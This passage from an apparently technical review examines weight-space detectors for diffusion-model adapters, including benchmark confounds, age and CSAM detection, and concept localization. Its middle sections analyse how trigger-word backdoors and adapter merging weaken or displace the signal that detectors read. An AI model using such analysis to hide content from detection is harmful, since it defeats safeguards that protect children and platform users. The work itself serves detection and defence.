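In the pairwise test, chance performance within a kind is good evidence that a method ignores dataset identity, but success could come from either dataset identity or image quality. To find out which, researchers could build two datasets from the same pictures, reduce the resolution of one, and train adapters on each. A method that told the adapters apart would be responding to image quality.

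### Recipe, label and caption controls in the u1 benchmark

Africa and colleagues tried to prevent recipe traces from the start. For each of the benchmark's 957 adapters, they drew the rank from 8, 16 and 32, the learning rate from 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the optimiser from Adam and AdamW, and varied the captions. They also cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images at random. These image changes probably weakened traces of the number of training images too, because Salama and colleagues found that flipping images cut their accuracy at predicting that number from 86% to 60%.

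They then trained classifiers to predict the training recipe from u1. On adapters where u1 identified the subject with an AUROC of 0.95, the AUROC was 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for optimiser. The 0.43 is presumably noise, and noise of that size could also explain the 0.55.

Because the recipe was assigned at random, an adapter's rank doesn't help predict its subject, so the benchmark score can't come from rank even if u1 reveals it. The recipe classifiers' failure to predict the recipe from u1 matters more for public adapters, where rank and subject are correlated. If u1 contains no trace of the recipe, a detector that uses u1 can't learn the training habits of people who make explicit adapters.

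That second protection holds only for the recipes tested, and their range was narrow. The tested ranks of 8, 16 and 32 cover about 66% of the public adapters with a known rank in the researchers' survey, but the median explicit SDXL adapter has a rank of 64. Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay, so we expect them to be hard to tell apart. Every adapter was trained for 100 passes over its images at the same resolution, which leaves the effects of training length and resolution untested.

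Two further controls check the procedure. Shuffling the subject labels at random lowered the AUROC to 0.500, and replacing the u1 vectors with random numbers gave 0.506. These results rule out mistakes such as test adapters leaking into the training set, and show that having 12,480 inputs is not enough to produce a high score. They can't rule out recipe or dataset traces, because a detector that recognised only datasets would also pass both tests. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the dataset as well as to the subject.

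The last control concerns the captions. If every bird adapter had captions containing the word "bird", a classifier might detect that word's effect on the weights rather than the effect of the pictures. Africa and colleagues trained some adapters with random captions and could still identify their subjects, with an AUROC of 1.00 compared with 0.99 for real captions, so u1 doesn't depend on the wording. They don't report the same test for v1, the input direction, which is more likely to reflect words.

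### One face dataset, many image generators

Most of the benchmark's seven categories each come from a separate image collection. The detector separated land-cover adapters perfectly, for example, but their images came from satellites and would look different from the other collections' photographs whatever they showed. The age test is more convincing than the seven-category test because all 300 face adapters come from one dataset, AI-Face. A classifier told children, youths and adults apart with a score of 0.993, and Africa and colleagues argue that dataset-level differences in composition, resolution or image quality can't explain this result.

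The argument is weaker than it looks, because AI-Face is itself assembled from 28 subsets, with fake faces from 37 generation methods (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Face*). One generator, DCFace, supplied about 529,000 of the 1.2 million fake faces, while Midjourney supplied 100. The researchers cropped every image around the face, which makes the framing more uniform, but some generators, including StarGAN and Midjourney, leave distinctive patterns in an image's frequencies (how its fine and coarse detail is distributed).

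This matters only if the generators produced different mixes of ages. Suppose 60% of the child faces came from one generator, but only 20% of the adult faces did. Adapters trained on child faces would then contain more of that generator's patterns, and a classifier could use those patterns to predict age. Africa and colleagues could check this by using the same number of faces from each generator for every age group, or by training the detector on some generators and testing it on others. Without such a check, the age result is good evidence of a content signal but doesn't completely rule out image source as the explanation.

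### Birds from two sources

Africa and colleagues tested dataset identity more directly using birds, which appear in two of the benchmark's collections: CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and iNaturalist, which includes a genus of woodpeckers. They trained a detector to separate bird adapters from all others, using birds from only one collection, and tested whether it recognised birds from the other.

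| Birds used in training | Birds used in testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | Both sources | 0.957 |
| iNaturalist | CUB-200 | 0.85 |
| CUB-200 | iNaturalist | 0.77 |

Both transfer scores are well above chance. The non-bird adapters included butterflies from iNaturalist, so the detector couldn't succeed by classifying every iNaturalist adapter as a bird adapter. Bird adapters from different sources must therefore share something related to birds. Africa and colleagues conclude that u1 encodes the subject and not merely the dataset.

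A good part of the usual signal also appears to depend on the source. With both sources in training, the detector ranks 4.3% of pairs wrongly, compared with 15% or 23% when the birds come from an unseen source. In the bell-curve model used earlier for the U-Net regions, the distance between birds and everything else shrinks from 2.4 standard deviations to 1.5 or 1.0. Having fewer training examples is unlikely to be the main reason, since each source has about 100 bird adapters and the detector's performance levels off at around 80 per category.

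The difference between the two directions also suggests that the detector uses dataset identity. When the training birds come from CUB-200, every CUB-200 adapter in training is a bird adapter and every iNaturalist adapter is not. The detector can do well by learning to recognize CUB-200 adapters, and may even learn to treat adapters that resemble iNaturalist's as "not a bird". It will then give iNaturalist's woodpeckers low scores. When the training birds come from iNaturalist, that collection supplies both birds and non-birds, so the detector has to learn something about birds, and it transfers better.

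Differences in content could still explain part of the drop. Woodpeckers are only one kind of bird, and photographs in the two collections may show birds at different distances or against different backgrounds. A cleaner test would use the same species, as well as non-birds, from both sources.

### 100,000 adapters with one recipe

Researchers can also hold the recipe constant instead of randomising it. For *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) trained 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageNet images. The adapters cover 264 classes in ten general categories, such as dogs, airplanes and fruit. Each adapter changes the query and value projections in the U-Net's attention layers, and was trained for 200 steps with a rank and α of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The number of training images per adapter varied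 from four to 15.

The researchers then predicted the general category from different descriptions of the weights, using collections of increasing size. With ten equally common categories, random guessing is right 10% of the time.

| Description of the weights | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 adapters | 50,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99,648 weights | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| Principal components (200, 200 and 1,000) | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
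| Summary statistics of each matrix | 33.2% | 44.2% | 63.7% |
| Five or seven statistics of the whole adapter | 16.2% | 64.8% | 93.2% |

Compressing adapter weights into principal components (the directions along which adapters vary most) helps when examples are scarce, but with 50,000 adapters, using all the weights works better. The ranking of large and small components in an ablation could likewise reverse as the collection grows.

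Raw weights are unusually easy to read when the update has rank one, because its two factors are then fixed up to scale and sign, and each already points along a singular direction. This may be why the raw weights worked here but did so poorly in Han and colleagues' celebrity-face experiments.

The last row of the table is hard to believe. In it, the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum of an entire adapter identify its category 93.2% of the time. The same kinds of statistics, taken separately for each matrix, reach only 63.7%, even though they contain nearly all the information in those five numbers. The last row is also within about one percentage point of the first at all three sizes. An error seems at least as likely as a real effect, and someone should repeat the experiment before concluding that a few statistics are enough.

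Some images must also appear in more than one adapter's training set. The 50,000 adapters include about 190 per specific class, which would need around 1,800 different images without reuse, but ImageNet classes typically have about a thousand. Duszenko and Bielak don't report keeping shared images out of the test set, so part of the improvement at 50,000 adapters may come from recognising the same images.

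Duszenko and Bielak also tested single layers, using the collection of 1,000 adapters. The best value projection in cross-attention identified the category 97.01% of the time, and the query projections did nearly as well. Most self-attention layers were close to the 10% expected by chance, and a few reached about 60%. They conclude that cross-attention has the dominant role in adapting the model.

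The captions offer another explanation. Every adapter was trained with the prompt "a photo of sks" followed by the name of its general category, which is exactly what the classifier had to predict. In cross-attention, the word can leave a trace in both kinds of matrix:

- The value projection takes the prompt's text vectors as its input, so training can write the category word into the input side of the update.
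- The query projection takes image features as its input, but its output is compared with the keys, which come from the prompt. The error signal for a query is a weighted sum of those keys, so the category word can affect the output side.

Neither route exists in self-attention, so the pattern across layers is what we would expect if the classifier were mostly detecting the caption. The pattern could also arise if cross-attention learned more about the pictures. Training the same adapters with the caption "a photo of sks thing" would separate the two explanations. The u1 benchmark suggests that pictures matter too, because its random captions did not reduce performance and its self-attention layers together reached an AUROC of 0.937.

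Because the recipe never varies, differences in rank, learning rate or number of steps can't explain any of these results. But the experiment can't show whether the classifiers would work on adapters trained with other recipes. A rank-64 adapter trained for 2,000 steps might give the classifiers quite different inputs, even if it had been trained on the same photographs.

Duszenko and Bielak also built a set of 160 adapters to test for explicit content, and a classifier identified it from the raw weights with 98.1% accuracy. All the explicit images were anime or manga drawings and the ordinary ones came from ImageNet, so the classifier may have learned to separate drawings from photographs. Comparing explicit drawings with other drawings would be a much better test. The researchers also tried each layer separately and reported the best one. With only 32 test adapters, the best of 64 layers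 would score about 70% by luck on a single split even if none of them contained any information. Luck could therefore explain the 60% to 67% they report for the compressed descriptions, though not the 98.1%.

### Repeating the controls for each component

A detector can pass a control as a whole even if some of its components would fail. In Duszenko and Bielak's single-layer test, the classifier was right 97.01% of the time with the best layer but 15.6% of the time with all the weights from the same 1,000 adapters, because the other layers made it easier to overfit. A trace of the recipe could be hidden in the same way. The u1 vectors from all 16 blocks predict rank no better than chance, but the mid-block's vector alone might do better.

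To claim that a particular component carries a concept, researchers would need to run these checks on that component by itself:

1. Predict the rank, learning rate, training length and number of images from it, using adapters whose recipes cover the range that people really use.
2. Set its updates to the same norm in every adapter, refit the classifier, and see how much of the score remains.
3. Train on some datasets and test on others, with examples of both groups from every source.
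4. Repeat the test on adapters whose captions don't name the subject.
5. If it was the best of several components, measure its score again on adapters that played no part in choosing it.

The results can change which component looks most important. Suppose the encoder and the decoder both score 0.95 at separating birds from everything else, but on an unseen source the encoder scores 0.85 and the decoder 0.65. They would tie in the ordinary ablation, although much more of the decoder's score depends on the source. Africa and colleagues already have the adapters for this experiment. Running the bird test in both directions on each of the 16 blocks would take 32 small classifiers, without training any more image models.

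## Hidden, diluted and merged concepts, and the step from benign proxies to harmful ones

Almost every adapter in the ablations so far learned one subject openly, from images that all showed it. Adapters that people upload may instead respond only to a secret trigger word, learn their subject from a few images among many, or combine several older adapters. A component that identifies the subject in the simpler adapters may not do so in these, so researchers have to repeat the tests under each condition. Africa and colleagues did this for several conditions, mostly with age as the subject.

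### The age detector on unrelated adapters

The age detector, which had an AUROC of 0.993 on face adapters, gives each adapter separate probabilities for child, youth and adult. It has no "none of these" option, so the best it can do for an adapter trained on birds or textures is give each age a probability of about 0.333.

Africa and colleagues ran the detector on 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The highest of its three probabilities averaged 0.367 and never passed 0.7, their threshold for a confident answer. No probability passed 0.7 on the 657 adapters outside the age category in the main benchmark either, which include the wildlife genera. An age detector for SDXL also gave no confident answers on 627 unrelated adapters.

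Zero errors in 627 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, or nearly 500 false flags per 100,000 uploads. Many real uploads show people, and those are harder to tell apart from the target than uploads that show birds.

The researchers therefore tried 100 adapters trained on people, without age labels. The detector again gave no confident predictions, and its highest probability averaged 0.40. They conclude that it responds to age, not just to faces. However, if most people in those training images were adults, a detector that could recognise age in any face should have confidently classified the adapters as "adult". Its uncertainty would then suggest that the age signal it learned from the AI-Face dataset doesn't carry over well to faces from other sources. If each adapter's images showed people of many ages, uncertainty would be the correct result. Labelling the ages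 in those images would show which explanation is correct.

The detector also needed labelled examples. Africa and colleagues tried two methods that learn what most adapters look like and flag anything unusual. They left out one category at a time and checked whether the methods flagged it. The AUROC was 0.96 for textures and 0.92 for scenes, but 0.49 for age, which is no better than chance. Yet with labels, age was one of the easiest categories to recognise. This could happen if the face adapters form a tight group that is no further from the other adapters than those are from each other. A classifier with labels could then separate the group even though its members are not outliers. An ablation that ranked components by how unusual their weights are could therefore miss the component where age is easiest to read.

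### Mixed training sets

To test detection when only some of the training images show the target, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of child and adult faces, with 30 adapters at each of nine levels from 10% to 90% child faces. They applied the existing detector, which had never been trained on a mixture. The probability it gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the order matches perfectly). On average, the probability crossed the midpoint when about 55% of the faces were children.

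The detector therefore responds to the amount of child content, but an adapter with a small share of it would usually score below the midpoint. To catch such adapters, a platform would need a lower threshold, which would produce more false flags.

The average doesn't show how the weights change in each block. The leading output direction u1 might turn gradually from "adult" towards "child" in every block, or it might switch abruptly at a different share in each block, which would also produce a smooth average. If the switch is abrupt, child content would be detectable in some blocks at much lower shares than in others, and a detector could give those blocks more weight. Comparing each block's u1 across the nine steps would distinguish these two possibilities without training any new adapters.

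A second experiment mixed face images into unrelated training sets. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the images, a classifier could tell the mixed adapters from pure ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. At 50% faces, it made no errors. This task was easier than the first experiment's, because the classifier only had to tell some faces from none, so the apparently much greater sensitivity isn't directly comparable. The experiment didn't test the harder task of finding a few child faces among many adult faces.

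### Age behind a trigger word

Africa and colleagues also trained 60 adapters to produce an age group only in response to a rare trigger word. They included ordinary images in the training so that the model would behave normally without the trigger. Another 60 adapters learned age without a trigger word.

| Age group | Learned openly | Learned behind a trigger | Trigger score, from chance (0%) to perfect (100%) |
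|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.00 | 0.96 | 92% |
| Youth | 1.00 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Average of all three | 1.00 | 0.83 | 66% |

These scores are AUROCs, for which chance is 0.5, but the paper compares them with a "chance floor" of 0.33, the accuracy of random guessing among three groups. Against 0.5, the score for children is still strong, but the score for youths is weak. If each age group had 20 adapters, the margin of error on the youth score would be about ±0.15, so the score would be only just distinguishable from chance.

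It also matters which adapters the classifier was trained on. Africa and colleagues report the 0.83 "within the backdoor arm" and normally use five-fold cross-validation, which suggests that they trained and tested the classifier on trigger-bound adapters, although they don't say so outright. If so, the result shows that u1 still contains information about age, but not that this information lies along the same directions as in open adapters. A detector trained on open adapters could do considerably worse on trigger-bound ones.

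There is some reason to expect that, because a separate classifier could tell trigger-bound adapters from open ones perfectly, so their u1 vectors must differ systematically. The ordinary images added during training might explain much of the difference. Training a classifier on the 60 open adapters and testing it on the 60 trigger-bound ones would show how well the signal transfers. Repeating this separately for the encoder, mid-block and decoder would show whether the age signal stays in the same part of the U-Net. The published scores can't show this because they combine all 16 blocks.

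The paired adapters of Qiu and colleagues give a cleaner comparison for the input side of the update, because the two adapters in each pair differed only in their trigger. Meaningless triggers roughly doubled the average error of the prompt search, and for invented people on SDXL the error reached 0.358, above the limit of 0.3 for a successful search. A meaningless trigger thus weakens the evidence without removing it, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search does not show that an adapter is harmless.

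### When a merge displaces the target

People often combine adapters, such as one for a character and one for a drawing style, and they can save the result as a single file. Africa and colleagues work out when the target subject stops being the leading direction of such a merge. Take two rank-one updates to the same matrix:

H = τh uh vhᵀ and B = τb ub vbᵀ

H comes from the target adapter and B from the other one. τh and τb are their strengths. Assume that the output directions uh and ub are perpendicular, and that the input directions vh and vb are too. The merge is

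M = (1 − α)H + αB

where α is the other adapter's share. Because the directions are perpendicular, these two terms are already the singular value decomposition of M. Its singular values are (1 − α)τh and ατb, so the target leads as long as (1 − α)τh is larger than ατb. The two are equal at

α* = τh / (τh + τb)

If the target has strength 3 and the other update has strength 1, the threshold is 3/4 = 0.75:

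| Other adapter's share α | Target's strength in the merge | Other's strength in the merge | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Target |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tied |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Other |

At α = 0.8, the merge still contains the target at a strength of 0.6, but only as its second-strongest direction, so a detector that reads only u1 misses it. People also add adapters at full strength instead of averaging them, which gives the same directions as α = 0.5, with the stronger update's direction ranked first.

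The threshold applies to each matrix separately. If the target is relatively strong in some blocks and weak in others, a merge will displace it in only some of them. So the blocks that best identify a subject in clean adapters may not be the best ones in merges.

Keeping more than one direction can help. Suppose the other update has several pieces with strengths β1, β2, β3 and so on, from strongest to weakest, all perpendicular to each other and to the target. The target is then among the first k directions of the merge when

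(1 − α)τh > αβk

For example, if a target of strength 3 is merged in equal shares with another adapter whose pieces have strengths 12, 4 and 1, the target's strength becomes 1.5 and the others become 6, 2 and 0.5. The target is now the third strongest, so a detector would have to read at least three directions to include it. Reading only a few directions works well when the other adapter has few strong pieces. If it had 16 pieces of strength 4, the detector would need 17 directions.

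Reading three directions instead of one barely helped on the 957-adapter benchmark, but each of those adapters had only one subject, so the gain could be larger for merges. Merging can also change the order of the vectors. A classifier trained on clean adapters learns to recognise the subject mainly from the first vector of each block, which might come third in a merge. Researchers could include merges in the training set, or use a description that ignores the order, such as u1u1ᵀ + u2u2ᵀ + u3u3ᵀ.

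### Do real adapters have perpendicular directions?

The sharp threshold depends on the directions being perpendicular. If both updates instead respond to the same input direction, perhaps because both adapters' captions used the same words, the merge has a single piece whose output direction is a blend of uh and ub. With strengths of 3 and 1, this direction is 18 degrees from the target at α = 0.5 and 45 degrees at α = 0.75, so it turns gradually as α increases. Reading more directions doesn't help because there is no second piece. For other kinds of overlap, the Wedin bound limits the angle to 30 degrees at α = 0.5 but gives no limit from α = 0.6 on.

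Some evidence suggests that adapters overlap. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026), a study of adapters for image classifiers, argues that separate training runs on the same base model and task tend to produce positively correlated updates because they start with the same gradient. Image adapters that people merge normally share a base model, so two adapters with similar subjects might overlap for the same reason. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B had most of their information in 16 or fewer directions per layer.

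*LoRASpace* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured overlap in three collections of diffusion adapters. Keeping 99% of the adapters' squared strength required only 46% to 57% as many directions as the sum of their ranks. But the paper attributes most of this saving to weak directions within each adapter and to the limited width of the layers, not to similarity between adapters. For example, ten rank-128 adapters have 1,280 directions in total, enough to fill a 1,280-dimensional output space, so an eleventh would have to overlap with them whatever its subject. Two adapters leave far more room, so the perpendicular model may be a fair approximation for a merge of two unrelated subjects, but it is less suitable for similar subjects or large merges.

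Even when the model fits, it describes only where a detector can find the target in the weights. Africa and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish what the merged model can generate. An SDXL experiment in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) supports this caution. It used random masks that never overlap to force the outputs of merged adapters to be perpendicular, but this separated the adapters' concepts in the images no better than masks that could overlap. In *SSR-Merge* (2026), Wei, Dong and colleagues found that after a standard merge of diffusion adapters, a prompt meant for one adapter also strongly activated others.

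### Age is only part of the harmful concept

CSAM involves both children and sexual content, and the age tests cover only the first. Even a perfect age detector would flag adapters made for family portraits or picture books. A platform could flag an adapter only when a second detector also finds sexual content. This would remove most of those false flags, but it works only if both detectors can still detect their concepts in an adapter that learned them together.

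The merging model gives one possible reason they might not. If sexual content produces a piece of strength 3 in an update and age produces one of strength 1, u1 will mainly reflect the sexual content, and the age signal will rank second. Training on both at once might also produce a single direction that resembles neither. Africa and colleagues describe their mixture experiment as evidence that a detector trained on a proxy can generalise towards the harmful target, but the mixtures varied only in age. The tests on unrelated adapters also left out adult sexual content, which is probably the hardest harmless category to separate from CSAM.

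Researchers can lawfully study combinations of concepts by using harmless subjects. They could train one detector to recognise birds using only photographs, and another to recognise watercolours using only pictures without birds. They would then apply both to adapters trained on watercolours of birds. Scoring each block separately would show whether the bird signal stays in the same blocks when the style changes. Success wouldn't guarantee that the same holds for harmful content, but failure would be a serious warning.

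### Tests on real harmful adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested Gaussian probing on real adapters specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held the adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or generated any images. They trained classifiers to distinguish these adapters from ordinary public adapters and from public adapters trained on adult sexual content.

| Base model | Harmful adapters | Noise latents per adapter | Share caught | Highest miss rate compatible with the result |
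|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 100% | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | 100% | 8% |
| FLUX | 74 | 4 | 100% | 4% |

The last column gives upper 95% limits, calculated from the number of adapters on the assumption that the adapters are independent. If several came from the same maker or the same images, the real uncertainty would be larger.

The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but 4.21% for FLUX, or about 4,200 per 100,000 ordinary uploads. It also flagged 1.90% of the FLUX adapters trained on adult content, although a figure caption in the paper gives 2% to 4% for adult adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of these adapters may have been trained on abuse images, in which case the flags would be correct.

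This is much more direct evidence than any proxy can give. Still, the harmful adapters and the public ones came from different places, so they may differ in training software, base checkpoint or recipe as well as in content. Outsiders can't check for such differences because the researchers, for good reason, withhold details about the harmful adapters. The researchers describe their results as evidence of separability in the current data, not of near-perfect detection in practice.

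The results don't identify which weights carry the signal. A classifier that used compressed weights had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87, much worse than Gaussian probing. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to having few examples and many inputs. The adapter's weights do contain the information that Gaussian probing detects, because only they can change the activations when the base model and the noise are held fixed.

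The recording points don't show where the signal comes from either, because updates elsewhere also affect the activations there. The researchers did not report a layer-by-layer comparison for the harmful adapters, and the u1 detector has no published results on harmful adapters.

An authorised organisation could fill much of this gap without generating any images. It could extract the u1 vectors from the 126 adapters on an ordinary CPU, apply the existing age detectors, and fit separate classifiers to each part of the network. The 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would reveal only large differences between the encoder, mid-block and decoder. The 74 FLUX adapters would allow a more precise comparison between blocks, and FLUX is the base model that most public adapters now use.

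## Removing components while the model runs: effects on generated images

Researchers have to switch off components of a model and look at the resulting images to find out which ones it needs to draw a subject. Most published experiments of this kind use base models rather than adapters, and target lawful concepts such as golf balls, painters' styles and adult nudity. They show how to run such a test and how much the result can depend on its design.

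### A functional ablation from start to finish

In a functional ablation, researchers generate images with the whole adapter, with each gate closed in turn, and with the base model alone, using the same prompts and starting noise each time. For a complete test, they need one set of prompts for the target concept, including some that tend to produce it without naming it, and another for unrelated subjects. They then score every set of images for the target concept, the unrelated subjects and image quality.

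Starting both versions of the model from the same noise lets researchers compare images in pairs, which reduces the effect of chance. With 500 independent images per version, if about half of each set shows the concept, the difference between the two percentages has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Pairing usually shrinks that margin because many of the paired images come out alike.

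The target score alone can't show whether an ablation removed one concept or damaged the model more broadly. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, set a small share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's weights to zero to stop it drawing one type of object at a time. When they took these weights from the residual connections, the share of images that a classifier recognised as the target fell from 78% to 19%, averaged over ten types of object. But the classifier's accuracy on the other nine types also fell, from 78% to 21%. The change had damaged the model's ability to draw objects in general, so the lower target score is not good evidence that the residual connections hold the concept.

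Scores for unrelated subjects can also miss some kinds of damage. A classifier may still recognise a church in a blurred picture, and a nudity detector may fail to detect a distorted body, so the removal would count as a success. Researchers therefore also measure image quality. They usually use FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better), and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

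The three scores tend to pull against each other. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to avoid nudity at three strengths:

| Erasing strength | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

FID also worsened from 13.7 to 17.3 between the first two strengths. The strongest setting removes little more nudity and does far more damage, but someone who looked only at the middle column would choose it. Likewise, in ablations, it is hard to rank two components unless removing them does similar damage to everything else.

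### Tracing concepts through the U-Net

The first studies to look for individual layers did so by repairing a broken run. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a method called causal tracing from research on language models. They generated each image in three ways, using captions such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh":

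- The clean run used the caption as written.
- The corrupted run added random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", so that the style disappeared.
- The restored run kept the noise but copied one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

The researchers counted a layer as causal if restoring it brought the style back. In the U-Net, causal layers were spread widely, with more in the decoder than in the encoder or mid-block, and they differed between kinds of concept. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, while cross-attention in the mid-block could restore actions. Most cross-attention layers could restore nothing. In the text encoder, the researchers found only one causal layer for all kinds of concept, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject.

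The result for style in the U-Net is odd because the first self-attention layer runs before any cross-attention layer. At the first denoising step, it receives only noise and the timestep, so its activations don't depend on the prompt. They can differ between prompts only from the second step on, after the rest of the network has begun adding the style to the latent. Copying them from the clean run therefore also copies part of an image that other layers helped produce, so it doesn't show that this layer's own weights store the style. The researchers also found that restoring certain layers could recover an image close to the original even when they had added noise to the whole prompt, which fits this explanation.

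The text-encoder result has better support because the researchers also edited the weights. Changing one matrix in the first self-attention layer removed styles and objects from the images, while the same edit in the other 11 layers did not.

Causal tracing transferred poorly to newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single causal layer in SDXL's text encoders and no strong causal layers in the U-Net of DeepFloyd, another image generator. They proposed LocoGen, which changes the prompt in a few neighbouring cross-attention layers. For example, most layers receive "a dog in the style of Van Gogh" while the chosen ones receive "a dog in the style of painting". If the Van Gogh style disappears, the chosen layers control it. LocoGen tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and looks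 for the smallest size that works.

Two of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 were enough to control style, and two others controlled objects. In SDXL, three of the 70 layers controlled style and five controlled objects. OpenJourney, which is Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, had the same control layers as the original, so fine-tuning doesn't necessarily change them. In DeepFloyd, the control layers depended on the prompt. Layers starting at the sixth controlled who appeared as the British monarch, and layers starting at the twelfth controlled who appeared as the US president.

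LocoGen's success with cross-attention doesn't necessarily contradict causal tracing, because the two methods test different things. Causal tracing tests whether a single layer is sufficient, by restoring the word in that layer while all the others still receive the corrupted version. LocoGen removes the word from a few layers and leaves it in the rest, which tests whether those few are necessary. If several layers have to work together to produce a style, each group of them can be necessary even though no single layer is sufficient.

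LocoGen also leaves every weight in place. It finds where the U-Net takes in the words "Van Gogh", but the weights that turn those words into brushstrokes could be elsewhere. The test cannot identify feed-forward or residual layers because they don't receive the prompt directly.

### Changing the prompt in FLUX

Researchers have run similar tests on diffusion transformers such as FLUX. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, first rank the blocks by how much the words for a concept add to the image. At each block, they calculate how much text token j contributes to image position i:

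c_ij = ‖Σ_h a_ij^h · v_j^h · W_O^h‖

The sum runs over the attention heads h, which are parallel copies of the attention operation. Here a is the attention weight, v is the token's value vector, and W_O is the output projection. The researchers average the result over all image positions, prompts and random seeds. They then give the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert", and check whether Batman disappears from the image.

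One study tested FLUX and two other transformers, PixArt-α and SANA, on six kinds of concept, including nudity and gore. Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, changing the prompt in the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. Artists' styles also differed from each other in PixArt-α, where four blocks were enough to remove about 80% of them but Van Gogh's took around 12. A block that matters for one harmless proxy may therefore not matter for another, let alone for harmful content.

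Yang and colleagues used a similar test to decide which blocks of FLUX their SplitFlux adapters should train. They changed either the object or its colour in the prompt, and counted how often the image followed the new prompt. Each test used 100 images, from ten pairs of prompts and ten random seeds.

| Blocks that received the new prompt | New object appeared | New colour appeared |
|---|---|---|
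| 1–19 (double-stream) | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 (single-stream) | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

The paper concludes that the single-stream blocks are critical for image generation, and that the early ones control content while the later ones control style. The test changed only colour, so "style" is too broad a term.

The double-stream blocks seem to have almost no influence in the first row, probably because the experiment's design cancels much of their effect. FLUX updates its text vectors in every block and passes them on to the next. The researchers ran each prompt separately, saved the text vectors at every block, and inserted those of the new prompt into a third run at the chosen blocks. If the new text had continued past block 19, blocks 20 to 57 would have received it, much as they did in the second row, and the new object should have appeared nearly every time.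 It never appeared, so the third run must have gone back to the old prompt's text at block 20.

This reset discarded any changes the first 19 blocks had made to the text. The first row therefore shows only that the image stream retains little information about the object or colour from blocks 1 to 19 after the later blocks have run. In the second row, by contrast, the vectors inserted at block 20 had already passed through all 19 double-stream blocks in the new prompt's own run, so the 100% includes the effect of those blocks.

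The result for blocks 20 to 29 is more convincing. The text went back to the old prompt at block 30, but the new object still appeared in every image. Blocks 20 to 29 must therefore have passed the object to the image stream, and the 28 later blocks didn't undo it.

Zarei and colleagues also overwrite FLUX's text vectors at the chosen blocks, but their test could have the reverse bias. If the neutral text passes from a chosen block to later ones, changing one early block removes the concept from much of the network and makes that block look more important than it is. Researchers using this kind of test should report results both with and without resetting the text afterwards.

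The role of the double-stream blocks matters for adapters because the FLUX detector built by Africa and colleagues reads only those blocks. An adapter's update to these blocks could change the text vectors that all 38 later blocks receive. Researchers could test this by closing the adapter's gates in blocks 1 to 19, letting the text vectors continue normally, and checking whether the subject disappears from the image.

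### Training adapters in only a few blocks

Yang and colleagues also trained adapters in the single-stream blocks and then switched off parts of them. When they generated images with only the updates to blocks 20 to 29, the "content" blocks, the subject often lost its identity or structure. Adding the updates to blocks 30, 31 and 32 one by one restored the identity but also brought in more and more of the original style. The boundary between content and style is therefore much less sharp in a trained adapter than the prompt test suggests.

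The idea of assigning content and style to different blocks comes from *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA* (2024). B-LoRA combines a training restriction with a functional ablation. It picks two blocks of SDXL by changing the prompt in one block at a time, then trains an adapter in just those two blocks on a single image. To draw one image's subject in another image's style, a user loads the content block from the first image's adapter and the style block from the second's.

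Later work found that two blocks were not enough. *UnZipLoRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports that B-LoRA fails to recover a subject's appearance without its original style, and divides content and style more finely across all the blocks in the U-Net's decoder. *ConsisLoRA* (2025) reports that content leaks into the style block when both blocks train together. It largely avoids this by training the content block first, then freezing it while the style block trains.

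That leak is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from training restrictions. The style block can evidently hold content as well as style, since otherwise the order of training wouldn't matter. What it ends up holding depends partly on what the other block has already learned.

Hu (2026), in *Abstract-LoRA*, added a third block to preserve complicated backgrounds. Changing "plain background" to "complex background" in this block's prompt altered the background but not the person in front of it. Hu then tested the method on four kinds of scene and scored how well the results kept the content of one image and the style of the other. Averaged over the four, the scores were as follows:

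| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA, two blocks | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| With a third block for background | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Third block plus a separate colour adapter | 0.56 | 0.91 |

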